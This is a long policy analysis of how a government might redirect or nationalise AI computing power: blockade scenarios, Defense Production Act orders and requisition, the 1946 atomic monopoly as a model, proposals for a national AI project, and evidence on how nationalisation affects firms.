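A blockade would narrow America's lead over China in AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which gives 28 million and 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the start of the blockade. If 9 per cent fail each year in both countries, and Huawei keeps adding the 880,000 a year that Epoch AI expects for 2026, the American lead would shrink from about seven to one to less than five to one after two years. Huawei might not keep up that pace, because part of its 2026 output relies on stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory. Still, a long blockade would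 hold America back more than China in an AI race, even if China's wider economy lost more.

### Contracts, orders and requisition

A government that wanted to redirect these chips would have to deal with only a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments own little of it, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that their share of the largest systems has been shrinking.

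Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, only roughly 40 per cent of the world total. The five were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI. Much of the rest was used to run jobs for other cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Google's and Meta's services. A government could therefore take a large amount of computing power from advertising without stopping any training runs.

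| Method | What the government gets | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a cloud company | Time on chips the company can spare | Whatever the market asks, unless agreed beforehand | Tenants with long leases keep their chips |
| Compulsory order | First claim on services the company sells | The price of a comparable ordinary order | Doesn't easily reach chips a company uses only itself |
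| Requisition of a site | The whole data centre | Just compensation | Needs a legal basis, and the owner's engineers |

Contracts are the quickest way to get computing power if officials signed them before the crisis, but they would be expensive to sign once it had begun. Renting two million H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of the world's stock, for a year would cost $35 billion at $2 per chip-hour, and $105 billion if rents tripled. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud services, so a rated order under the Defense Production Act could cover most of the capacity they rent out, as long as Congress hadn't let the Act lapse.

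Requisition would be most useful against companies that keep their computing power for themselves. Meta is the clearest case, because it has no cloud division. But the surviving seizure laws were written for factories, so the president would probably need a new law first.

Requisition wouldn't necessarily be cheaper either. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government, which had taken a tugboat during the war, did not have to pay for the rise in value caused by its own wartime demand. A blockade would raise data-centre rents mostly by cutting off supply rather than by increasing government demand, so an owner could probably claim much of the increase.

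A government would need to keep the staff, as Roosevelt did at the plants he seized. This would matter especially for Google's and Amazon's own chips, which depend on software that few outsiders know well. Officials would also have to find out whose work they were stopping. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that other sites belong partly to outside investors or serve as security for loans. A single seizure could therefore lead to several claims for compensation.

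One site would be enough for a large training run. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. It was 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and would reach about a million by mid-2026 if the trend continued. A site that size would still hold less than 3 per cent of the world's stock. A government that wanted a fifth of the total would need data centres from several companies, and giving orders to a few head offices would be far more practical than sending soldiers to dozens of sites.

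Washington's orders would be less reliably obeyed abroad. If the United States hosts 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 10 per cent, other countries host the remaining 18 per cent, about 7 million H100-equivalents. American companies own a good part of that. In a blockade, those countries would be just as short of chips and could requisition the data centres on their own soil. Washington might then order an American company to free its chips in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi for American use, while the local government ordered the staff there not to.

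## The atomic monopoly of 1946 and proposals to copy it for AI

In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress put a whole technology under state ownership in peacetime. Some people who expect AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons have proposed or predicted that the government will do something similar with AI laboratories and their chips. Most of them cite the Manhattan Project, the army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The 1946 law is a better guide to the control of hardware, because Congress had to decide who could own the plants and materials after the war.

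### What the state owned from 1946

The Manhattan Project built its own plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and hired companies such as DuPont to run them. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred these plants to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it the only lawful owner of fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs) and of nearly every plant that could make it. Congress exempted only research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Existing owners of fissile material lost title to it and received just compensation.

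Contractors could keep running the plants, but they needed permission to subcontract and had to accept frequent inspections. The Commission could lend fissile material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who broke the rules. Private companies still mined uranium, but needed a licence to sell it. Congress also allowed licences for other commercial uses, except for activities that produced fissile material. A uranium-fuelled reactor always makes some plutonium, so nobody could build a private nuclear power station. Historians at the NRC, today's nuclear regulator, call the result a "virtual government monopoly".

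The rules on information went even further than those on property. Congress classed all data about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power as "restricted data" unless the Commission cleared it for publication. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out without government help. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate people before they got access to restricted data. The government also revoked patents that were useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, again with compensation.

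### Why Congress let companies in

Congress loosened the monopoly in two steps, in 1954 and 1964.

| | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Private, with a licence to sell it | Same | Same |
| Fissile material | State-owned | State-owned, rented to licensed users | Private ownership under licence |
| Plants that make fissile material | State-owned, except small research plants | State-owned, except small research plants and licensed ones | Same |
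| Power reactors | No private ones | Private, under licence | Same |
| Atomic weapons | State-owned | Same | Same |

By 1954 nuclear technology had advanced beyond what the 1946 law anticipated. That February, President Dwight Eisenhower reminded Congress that an atomic submarine had seemed a doubtful idea in 1946, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*. The navy had launched one in January. Companies wanted to build reactors too. Time reported that the Commission had set up five teams of two companies each to study nuclear power. After some optimistic results, the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, recommended letting private firms own reactors.

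According to Time, the commissioners who argued for the new law in 1954 warned that "complete Government dominance" could change American society as much as nuclear power itself. Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President*, gave the more practical reason that the law would relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of the commercial side. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* says that critics also objected to needless secrecy, which kept technical information from other countries.

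The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) lets the government take the technology back in an emergency. Under section 108, if Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Commission may suspend licences, recover fissile material, enter private plants and order their operation. It must pay just compensation for any damage. This would be a useful model for large AI data centres. If operators needed a licence with a similar clause, they would know the risk before they built, and a takeover would have the authority from Congress that President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. But the clause only takes effect when Congress declares an emergency, and a president in a long AI race might not be able to persuade Congress to declare one.

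After 1954, power companies owned their reactors but rented the fuel from the government. In August 1964 Congress ended the government's automatic ownership of fissile material, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile. The reasons seem to have been mostly commercial. Utilities had begun to order reactors without subsidies, the government had money tied up in fuel, and uranium miners needed other customers because the Commission was buying less. Congress stated in the same law that private ownership did not reduce the government's power to regulate (CustomsMobile reprints the clause). U.S. Code's *Production facilities* still makes the government the sole owner of plants that produce fissile material, with some exceptions, such as licensed plants.

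The monopoly on power reactors lasted eight years and the monopoly on nuclear fuel lasted eighteen, though the arms race with the Soviet Union continued throughout. Congress relaxed both because the technology had become useful to civilians. AI chips already have civilian uses, so a similar monopoly would face pressure to end from the start.

### Four ideas for state control of AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this idea in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the government to take charge as AI systems approach superintelligence, the point at which they are much smarter than people. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. It wanted the US to be first to build artificial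 general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Two others describe what might happen without recommending it. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has two endings, and in one of them the president concentrates computing power in a single company. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the government would gain control gradually, through smaller measures they called "soft nationalization".

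| | What triggers it | What happens to the chips | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A consensus that superintelligence is near, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories | The merged laboratories use every chip they can find, and Congress pays for vast new data centres | The government, probably through a joint venture with laboratories and cloud companies |
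| US-China Commission | The race with China | Owners keep them, but the project's orders come first | Companies, under long federal contracts |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company has to slow down to make its AI safe while China is close behind | Five trailing companies sell most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent | A committee of officials and company executives |
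| Soft nationalization | One security concern after another | Reporting duties first, then permits and caps, then central allocation, and state ownership only as a last resort | Companies, but officials can block more and more decisions |

The Commission's plan resembles the Manhattan Project least, despite the name. The Commission asked Congress for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give goods in the "AI ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher grade of priority order under the Defense Production Act. If a whole industry's orders carried that rating, it would soon give them as little priority as an A-1 rating did in 1942.

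In *AI 2027* the president uses the Defense Production Act to make the trailing companies sell. The present Act probably doesn't allow this, because a forced sale looks like the requisition power that lapsed in 1953.

Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be occupied by soldiers. He thinks private firms will develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, and notes that his version would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme did. He predicted that the project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

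Cheng and Katzke think full nationalisation is unlikely because several of the companies are worth more than $1 trillion each and have built AI into the rest of their business. Events since then fit their prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. The government has demanded reports on large data centres, taken shares in Intel and threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, but it hasn't taken over any laboratory. However, the term "soft nationalization" is so broad that it covers nearly any government involvement. The mildest measures on their list, such as reporting large training runs, are ordinary regulation of the kind many private industries face.

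The government compares one of its AI projects, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. It relies on the department's own machines and agreements with companies, so the government does not take anyone's chips.

### How large a training run could a national project support?

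Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI, in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, and about 500 times as many as the largest run known at the time of writing. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

They reached the figure in two ways, the first of which starts from a budget. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and the Apollo moon programme cost 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware whose value for money improves by 30 per cent a year, would buy enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

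The second way assumes that the project takes over most of the AI chips in the country. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, kept America's share of them constant, and arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents. The size of the run is then:

chips × operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

= (27 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10^29

This uses 8-bit arithmetic, 100 days and the 40 per cent utilisation assumed in their budget calculation. They give 3 × 10^29 for this method, but the lower result is closer to their headline figure.

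The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is achievable because companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. They also suggest requisitioning power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer allows that, but the government could still place priority orders for turbines and perhaps for electricity.

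The five large companies in the CNAS study planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, nearly three times the Apollo figure. Not all of that is for AI or in the United States, but at Deloitte's figure of 60 per cent for servers, it would still buy about $420 billion of hardware. On the Epoch AI figures used for a Taiwan blockade, the United States will host about 28 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027, a year before Berg and Ho's deadline. That count includes chips from Google and other firms, which Berg and Ho left out. A state project would therefore add little money. Its main contribution would be to combine computing power that is now divided among rivals.

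Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. But the pooled chips would still be spread across many sites. If the largest AI data centre held about a million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and capacity kept doubling every seven months as it has recently, no site could hold 27 million until early 2029. Until then, the project would have to split one training run across dozens of distant sites or move millions of chips into new buildings.

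Such a run would also take up computing time worth about $130 billion, based on 27 million chips running for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour. That is a little more than the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year, at today's scale. Nearly every other user of AI chips in the country would have to stop for over three months.

Berg and Ho give several other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could start the project, but would also cut off its supply of chips. A sudden government purchase would push prices up. Developers also need smaller test runs before each big one, and these take time however many chips they have.

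### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 1946 the government was the only customer for fissile material, so its monopoly displaced no market, whereas AI chips have a mass market. If the government became the only buyer of Nvidia's data-centre products, it would have to spend more than $400 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate and then decide which companies could use them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the comparison with atomic bombs altogether. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay from June 2026 or soon after, reports him saying that he recommends Nvidia's chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

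Huang has an obvious interest in this argument because he sells the chips, and the comparison isn't entirely wrong. A reader of the online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* defended the comparison in a comment, noting that uranium enrichment is hard to do and fairly easy to monitor. AI's huge clusters of chips are a similar choke point, which electricity and the internet never had. A government could therefore control AI through hardware, but doing so could disrupt offices and hospitals, which a ban on private uranium enrichment would not.

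The difference in ownership is at least as important. The Commission inherited plants that the army had paid for, whereas the chips and data centres an AI project would need already have private owners, tenants and lenders. Renting all 28 million H100-equivalents in the country for a year would cost about $490 billion at $2 per chip-hour, four times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, at today's scale. The government could instead build its own data centres, as it built aluminium and rubber plants in the Second World War, but until there are more fabs, the chips it installed would come out of the supply for private customers.

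Secrecy would also be harder to impose. Most nuclear research took place inside a secret programme, while AI researchers have published their basic methods for years and companies give away the trained weights of many models. Courts have rarely tested secrecy by default, even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government won a temporary order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when others published similar information. A law that made new AI research secret from the moment of discovery would very likely face a First Amendment challenge.

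Both technologies depend on foreign supply, but at different stages. Most of the Manhattan Project's uranium came from the Belgian Congo as ore, which American plants could store and process. AI chips mostly leave Taiwan as finished processors, so a government that owned every data centre in America would still need TSMC. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. His examples of allies include Britain, Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, whose factories matter more to the project than anything the other three make.

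Fissile material also lasts longer than AI chips. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the state could control a stock of it indefinitely, but it would have to keep replacing its chips.

### The case for a takeover

Security is probably the strongest argument. A spy who copies an AI model's trained weights gets the model without paying for the chips that trained it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't check this, but AI companies are plainly a valuable target. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its models, and that only the government can vet staff strictly enough and physically defend the data centres.

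However, the government doesn't have to own a building to guard it. Private contractors already make classified weapons under federal security rules, and Congress could require the same protection for the largest data centres. State control wouldn't guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb while the army ran the project. A merged laboratory would also put all the best research in one place for a spy to steal.

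A second advantage of a single American project is that it would not have to race domestic rivals, whereas competing companies may skip safety tests to avoid falling behind. With a clear lead over China, the project could take a few extra months and still stay ahead. This is the reason for the forced sale in *AI 2027*, where the extra computing power makes up for time spent making the AI safe. The argument is sound if the lead is real, but stolen research would shrink the lead, and officials who took control to win a race may be reluctant to use it for anything else. A rule binding all the companies could also slow them together without a merger, though Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could act fast enough if AI systems began to improve themselves.

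The case for public control is that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would be a military weapon first, and that a democracy shouldn't leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He prefers institutions with centuries of practice in restraining power, such as courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's leading officials, whereas Congress as a whole knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

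### The case against a takeover

The main danger in a race is how the rival responds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would not wait quietly while the United States built a decisive weapon, and might sabotage the project. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *L* is what the rival would then lose, *s* is the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *c* is the cost of American retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

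*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*

A public crash programme raises *p*, and announcing that the winner will dominate the world raises *L*. If the work moves to one giant site, *s* probably rises too, because the attacker has only one target. So a more convincing case for the project in Washington gives Beijing a stronger reason to attack it. Defenders can reply that a private company about to build the same weapon would be just as alarming and easier to sabotage. That is true if China believes the company will succeed, but a government project would convince Beijing much sooner.

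The two governments may also misread much smaller steps. The Cairo Review describes Chinese analysts who already see American laboratories as part of the national security state, and American analysts who think Chinese laboratories are effectively nationalised. Each side can justify its own controls by pointing to the other's. An American takeover might give the Chinese government a reason to use its revised mobilisation law on Chinese data centres.

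Concentration of power is the most serious domestic objection. Today several companies compete, and each has some reason to expose the others' misconduct. In the *AI 2027* ending, one company controls half the world's AI computing power, and a small committee controls the company. Aschenbrenner answers that constitutional checks restrain governments better than they restrain chief executives. But these checks depend on many people being able to refuse to cooperate. In a footnote, he warns that a chief executive could overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same automation would let a president act without many of the officers and officials who might otherwise refuse.

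The 1946 law contained some protection against this. The president shared control with five commissioners, who needed Senate confirmation and served staggered terms. He could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw their work. An AI commission with similar rules would be safer than a project that answered only to the White House, though it would take longer to set up and reach decisions. It would also need its own technical staff, because otherwise it would have to accept what the laboratories told it.

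A takeover might also ruin the laboratories' work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a leading laboratory, argues that such laboratories depend on a few researchers whose knowledge nobody has written down. In the essay's imagined case, officials force a laboratory to remove a model's safety limits. Staff work shorter hours and document everything to protect themselves, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors then worry about political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. By the time the government rescues it in return for board seats, it has fallen behind its competitors.

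This is a thought experiment, and jhallard raises the main objection to it. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, fewer people will be able to disrupt a takeover by leaving, and a government that waits a few years might find a laboratory much easier to control. Evidence from several other industries on whether state control slows a firm down is also less uniform than this scenario suggests.

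Hardware is easier to take over than a research team. According to jhallard, redirecting new chip orders takes months or years, but a government could reassign a working data centre within weeks if the receiving laboratory had the staff to run it. Researchers who resign can't take the chips with them. But if the government lost the people who knew how to train new models, it could mostly only run existing ones, which would soon be out of date.

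### Positions taken in 2026

Few people who wrote about state control in 2026 wanted an outright takeover. The Cairo Review expects the American government to start with reports and safety tests, then require permission for some releases, and later direct computing capacity and claim priority for chips and electricity. Formal nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The likely triggers are an AI system with clearly dangerous abilities, a large training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough.

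By this account, the United States was in the first stage in mid-2026. An executive order had created a voluntary scheme in which laboratories give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Officials had also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after a warning that users could get round its safeguards, though there was no settled rule about who makes such decisions. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn went further, mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning.

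Adam Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalisation in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He also opposes government equity stakes, such as the 50 per cent that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He argues that if the government owned part of an AI company, officials would have to decide which firms and technical methods to support, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His alternative answers proposals to share AI's profits better than it answers the security argument, because a tax would not protect a data centre from spies.

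OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead suggested international supervision modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly with China as a member. IAEA inspectors can check a country's declared stocks of nuclear material against its accounts. Inspectors could count chips similarly, but they would also need to know what the chips were computing, and no government has yet agreed to disclose that.

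## What nationalisation and state ownership do to firms

No government has nationalised a leading AI chipmaker, so the evidence on the likely effects comes mostly from other industries. Economists have studied oil companies that governments took over, mainly in the 1970s, and thousands of firms that governments later sold. Private firms usually did better than state-owned ones, and oil companies became less productive after a takeover. But the exceptions are informative, and some of the damage came before the takeover.

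### When governments seize oil companies

Governments have mostly taken over oil companies when oil was expensive. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied takeovers between 1960 and 2006. In an earlier version, summarised on VoxEU, they counted 73 takeovers of foreign-owned producers up to 2002. Nationalisation was more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when a country's institutions put few limits on its rulers. The same country was also more likely to nationalise at times when its institutions were weaker.

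When the oil price rises, a government has more to gain by seizing an oil company. It could instead set a tax that rises with the price, which would leave the company a reason to keep investing, but no outside court can make the government keep its word about the tax. The company is safe only while the government expects to gain more from years of efficient private production than from taking everything now, and a price spike can change that. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which uses data on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, adds that even the best possible contract leaves some chance of seizure if the company doesn't know how much a seizure would hurt the government. Mahdavi (2014) argues that seizures also spread, because each one makes the next easier for other countries.

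The chip shortage of 2026 resembles an oil price spike because it makes existing plants and data centres more valuable to whoever controls them. The American president faces stronger constraints from courts and Congress than most governments in the oil data faced, so outright seizure should be less likely. Those constraints protect companies less well against pressure to accept a deal, as Intel did.

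### What happened to oil output

In *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”*, Çakır Melek (2014) compared oil output per worker before and after four takeovers. She divided each country's figure by the American one and scaled the results so that the year of the takeover equalled 100.

| Country | Takeover | Average of the five years before | Average of the five years after | Change |
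|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1967 | 37.8 | 26.6 | −30% |
| Colombia | 1974 | 194.4 | 77.5 | −60% |
| Peru | 1985 | 158.5 | 74.5 | −53% |
| Venezuela | 1975 | 130.9 | 86.4 | −34% |

These falls probably overstate the loss of efficiency. American output per worker rose by around 30 per cent between 1976 and 1985, which lowered every other country's figure relative to America's. The new state companies also hired many people, some of them to look for oil, and exploration doesn't add to output in the year it is done. The evidence is also weak, because it covers only four countries and lacks a proper control group.

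Venezuela is the best documented of the four. By 1985 its oil production had fallen to 45 per cent of its 1970 level, and its output per worker to 28 per cent. World oil production rose by about 31 per cent in the 1970s, so a general cut doesn't explain the fall. State ownership by itself doesn't explain it either, because Mexico had nationalised its oil in 1938 and its production more than quadrupled in the 1970s.

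Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke (2019), in *Pushing One's Luck*, use a much larger sample. They recorded whether oil exploration was under foreign control, domestic control (almost always by the state) or a partnership in up to 68 countries between 1867 and 2008, including 65 changes between these arrangements. Libya had 55 active drilling rigs before the revolution of 1969 but only seven by 1972, after Muammar Gaddafi had threatened to withdraw oil companies' concessions.

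A simple comparison could be misleading, because countries where oil is hard to find may be the ones that invite foreign companies in. Brunnschweiler and Poelhekke therefore used changes in other countries' ownership rules to predict changes in each country's own rules. They found that countries with foreign control of oil made about 43 per cent more giant discoveries in the following year than countries with domestic control. The simple comparison gave a difference of about 12 per cent. Countries with partnerships drilled more than twice as many exploratory wells as those with domestic control but made no more giant discoveries.

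The method assumes that a takeover abroad affects discoveries at home only by changing the home country's ownership rules. This is doubtful, since an oil company expelled from one country may drill more in another that was already open to it. The 43 per cent estimate could therefore be too high, though the direction of the effect fits the simple comparison and the Libyan case.

### State-owned and private firms compared

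Most research on state ownership outside the oil industry is about governments selling firms. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reviews these studies and direct comparisons of state-owned and private companies. In one such comparison, Dewenter and Malatesta used Fortune magazine's lists of the largest companies, mostly outside the United States, for 1975, 1985 and 1995. They found that private companies were significantly more profitable, after allowing for size, industry and the business cycle. The usual objection is that governments don't choose which firms to own or sell at random. They often own firms where markets were already working badly, and they tend to sell the healthiest firms first.

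Ehrlich and his co-authors used data on 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983 to estimate that moving from full state to full private ownership raised productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run. At that rate, a state airline would be 15 to 18 per cent less productive after ten years than it would have been under full private ownership. Selling only part of an airline made little difference.

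In Mexico, La Porta and López-de-Silanes followed 218 privatised firms. Output rose by 54 per cent while employment fell by half, and operating profitability rose by 24 percentage points. They attributed 64 per cent of that gain to higher productivity and 31 per cent to money that had previously gone to the laid-off workers. But in Britain, after adjusting for the business cycle, Martin and Parker found that fewer than half of the firms they studied did better after privatisation.

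Later work finds equally large differences between countries. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2005), in *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?*, tracked nearly all the manufacturers that were originally state-owned in four former communist economies. Selling a majority stake raised productivity by about 28 per cent in Romania and 22 per cent in Hungary, but only 3 per cent in Ukraine.

China's results also depend on which firms researchers study. Hsieh and Song found that privatisation added little to the country's growth, while Chen and colleagues found real gains. Wang's *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2025) can explain most of the disagreement. He used data on 372,813 manufacturers between 1998 and 2008 to estimate separately how well they used labour, capital and materials, and compared firms before and after privatisation with firms that stayed state-owned. Privatised firms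 soon used labour more efficiently because they shed surplus workers, but in the full sample the gain faded. It lasted among firms that already existed in 1998, which had the most surplus staff and are the ones Chen and colleagues studied. Privatisation brought no lasting gain in the use of capital.

The state firms that the government kept improved quickly too, and closed much of the gap with private firms. They used materials more efficiently than private firms did, which Wang thinks is probably because officials gave them better access to supplies. In a chip shortage, a state-owned firm could also get better access to wafers, but only at the expense of other firms.

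These studies are an uncertain guide to nationalisation, because a firm that gains from dismissing surplus workers after a sale won't necessarily hire surplus workers after a takeover, at least not soon. The closest American evidence comes from 17 firms in which the US government held shares it had seized as enemy property during the Second World War. Kole and Mulherin found that these firms performed about as well as comparable private ones. Their boards changed unusually often, but their managers stayed. Selection is less of a problem because the government had not picked the firms for being weak or important to its industrial policy, though the sample is small. The result suggests that a passive state shareholder may do little harm, but it is much weaker evidence about an active one.

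### Share prices after the American stakes of 2025 and 2026

The usual way to measure how investors reacted to Washington's stakes would be an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and subtracts that from its actual movement around the announcement. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rose 5.5 per cent on a day when the market rose 1.5 per cent, the news would account for about 4 percentage points. No event study of the American stakes seems to have appeared yet, and the published figures are raw price changes.

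Share prices have reacted very differently to state stakes. Schaeffer's Investment Research (2026) reports that on the day of their deals, MP Materials rose 50 per cent, Lithium Americas 23.3 per cent and Intel 5.5 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that MP Materials was up 87 per cent by late August 2026. Lithium Americas, however, had lost about half its value since its deal, according to the investment bank Jefferies, which concludes that a state stake alone is of little use in predicting where a share is heading.

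Fortune says there is "no doubt" that the government's involvement lifted many of these share prices. That is probably right for the first few days, partly because small investors were trying to guess which company would be next. Over longer periods, the effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Even the first-day jump in MP Materials' share price doesn't show what the government's shareholding was worth, because the Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years. Share prices also don't measure production, since investors might welcome a deal that protected a company's profits even if it built nothing.

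### How the fear of seizure deters investment

Oil companies in Venezuela cut investment long before the state took over the industry in 1975. In 1958 the government raised its share of oil profits from 50 to 65 per cent by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. The industry's capital spending fell by more than 70 per cent between 1958 and 1961, while oil investment elsewhere stayed stable, and it didn't recover until the takeover. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* estimates from prices and extraction costs that the companies began planning for a much shorter future in 1958. They pumped more from existing fields and looked for less new oil. A chipmaker in their position would run its existing lines hard and build its next fab in another country.

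The tax increase alone would have reduced investment, so fear of seizure can't explain the whole fall. Once the state owned the industry, investment rose more than tenfold in seven years, but the state had to make up for many years in which the private owners had stopped investing.

The size of this effect depends on two numbers. Let *V* be what a plant is worth to its owner if nobody takes it over, *q* the chance of a takeover and *c* the share of the value that the owner gets as compensation. Then:

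expected payoff = (1 − *q*)*V* + *qcV* = *V* × [1 − *q*(1 − *c*)]

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion to build and would be worth $22 billion in a country with no risk of takeover, after discounting its future earnings. For simplicity, suppose also that any takeover happens as soon as the fab opens.

| Chance of a takeover | No compensation | Half the value | 80% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.9 billion | $21.5 billion | $21.8 billion |
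| 10% | $19.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 20% | $17.6 billion | $19.8 billion | $21.1 billion |
| 40% | $13.2 billion | $17.6 billion | $20.2 billion |

The company builds only if the expected payoff exceeds $20 billion. At half compensation, a nationalisation risk of about 18 per cent is enough to stop it. A risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to roughly that over ten years, so a fairly remote threat can stop a large project if the expected profit is small.

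The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that a takeover is equally likely whatever the fab turns out to be worth, while the oil research found that governments seize assets when prices are high. Suppose the fab is equally likely to be worth $34 billion in a boom or $10 billion in a slump, so the average is still $22 billion. The government never takes it in a slump, but in a boom there is a 40 per cent chance that it seizes the fab and pays back only the $20 billion cost. The overall chance of a takeover is then 20 per cent, and each takeover costs the owner $14 billion. The expected payoff falls to $19.2 billion, which is less than the fab cost, so the company doesn't build, even though it would always get its money back after a seizure. Venezuela's law capped compensation similarly, at the net value of the companies' property and equipment. The American rule of just compensation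 normally follows market value, which would protect the owner much better.

A purchase guarantee can make up for the loss by paying the company in bad years for what it might lose in good ones. If the government promises to buy enough chips in a slump to keep the fab worth $15 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected payoff rises by $2.5 billion to $21.7 billion. If the government instead lends the company $10 billion for ten years at 4 per cent when the market rate is 7 per cent, the company saves $300 million a year. That saving is worth about $2.1 billion today, which would also bring the payoff back above $20 billion.

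Both remedies cost public money and do not reduce the risk of seizure. Promising in advance to pay full market value would be cheaper, because the government would pay nothing if it never seized the fab. With *c* at 1, the chance of a takeover no longer matters to an owner who cares only about money. But the company has to believe the promise, which is easier where courts can enforce it than it was in most of the oil states.

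In Çakır Melek's model of the Venezuelan oil industry, a sudden nationalisation would have been more disruptive at first than the one everybody expected, but would have left the state with higher profits in the long run. The model is built around a single country, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to other cases. The logic does apply to AI hardware, because a government that talks for years about taking over chip companies may lose investment even if it never acts.

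### Customers, staff, finance and rivals

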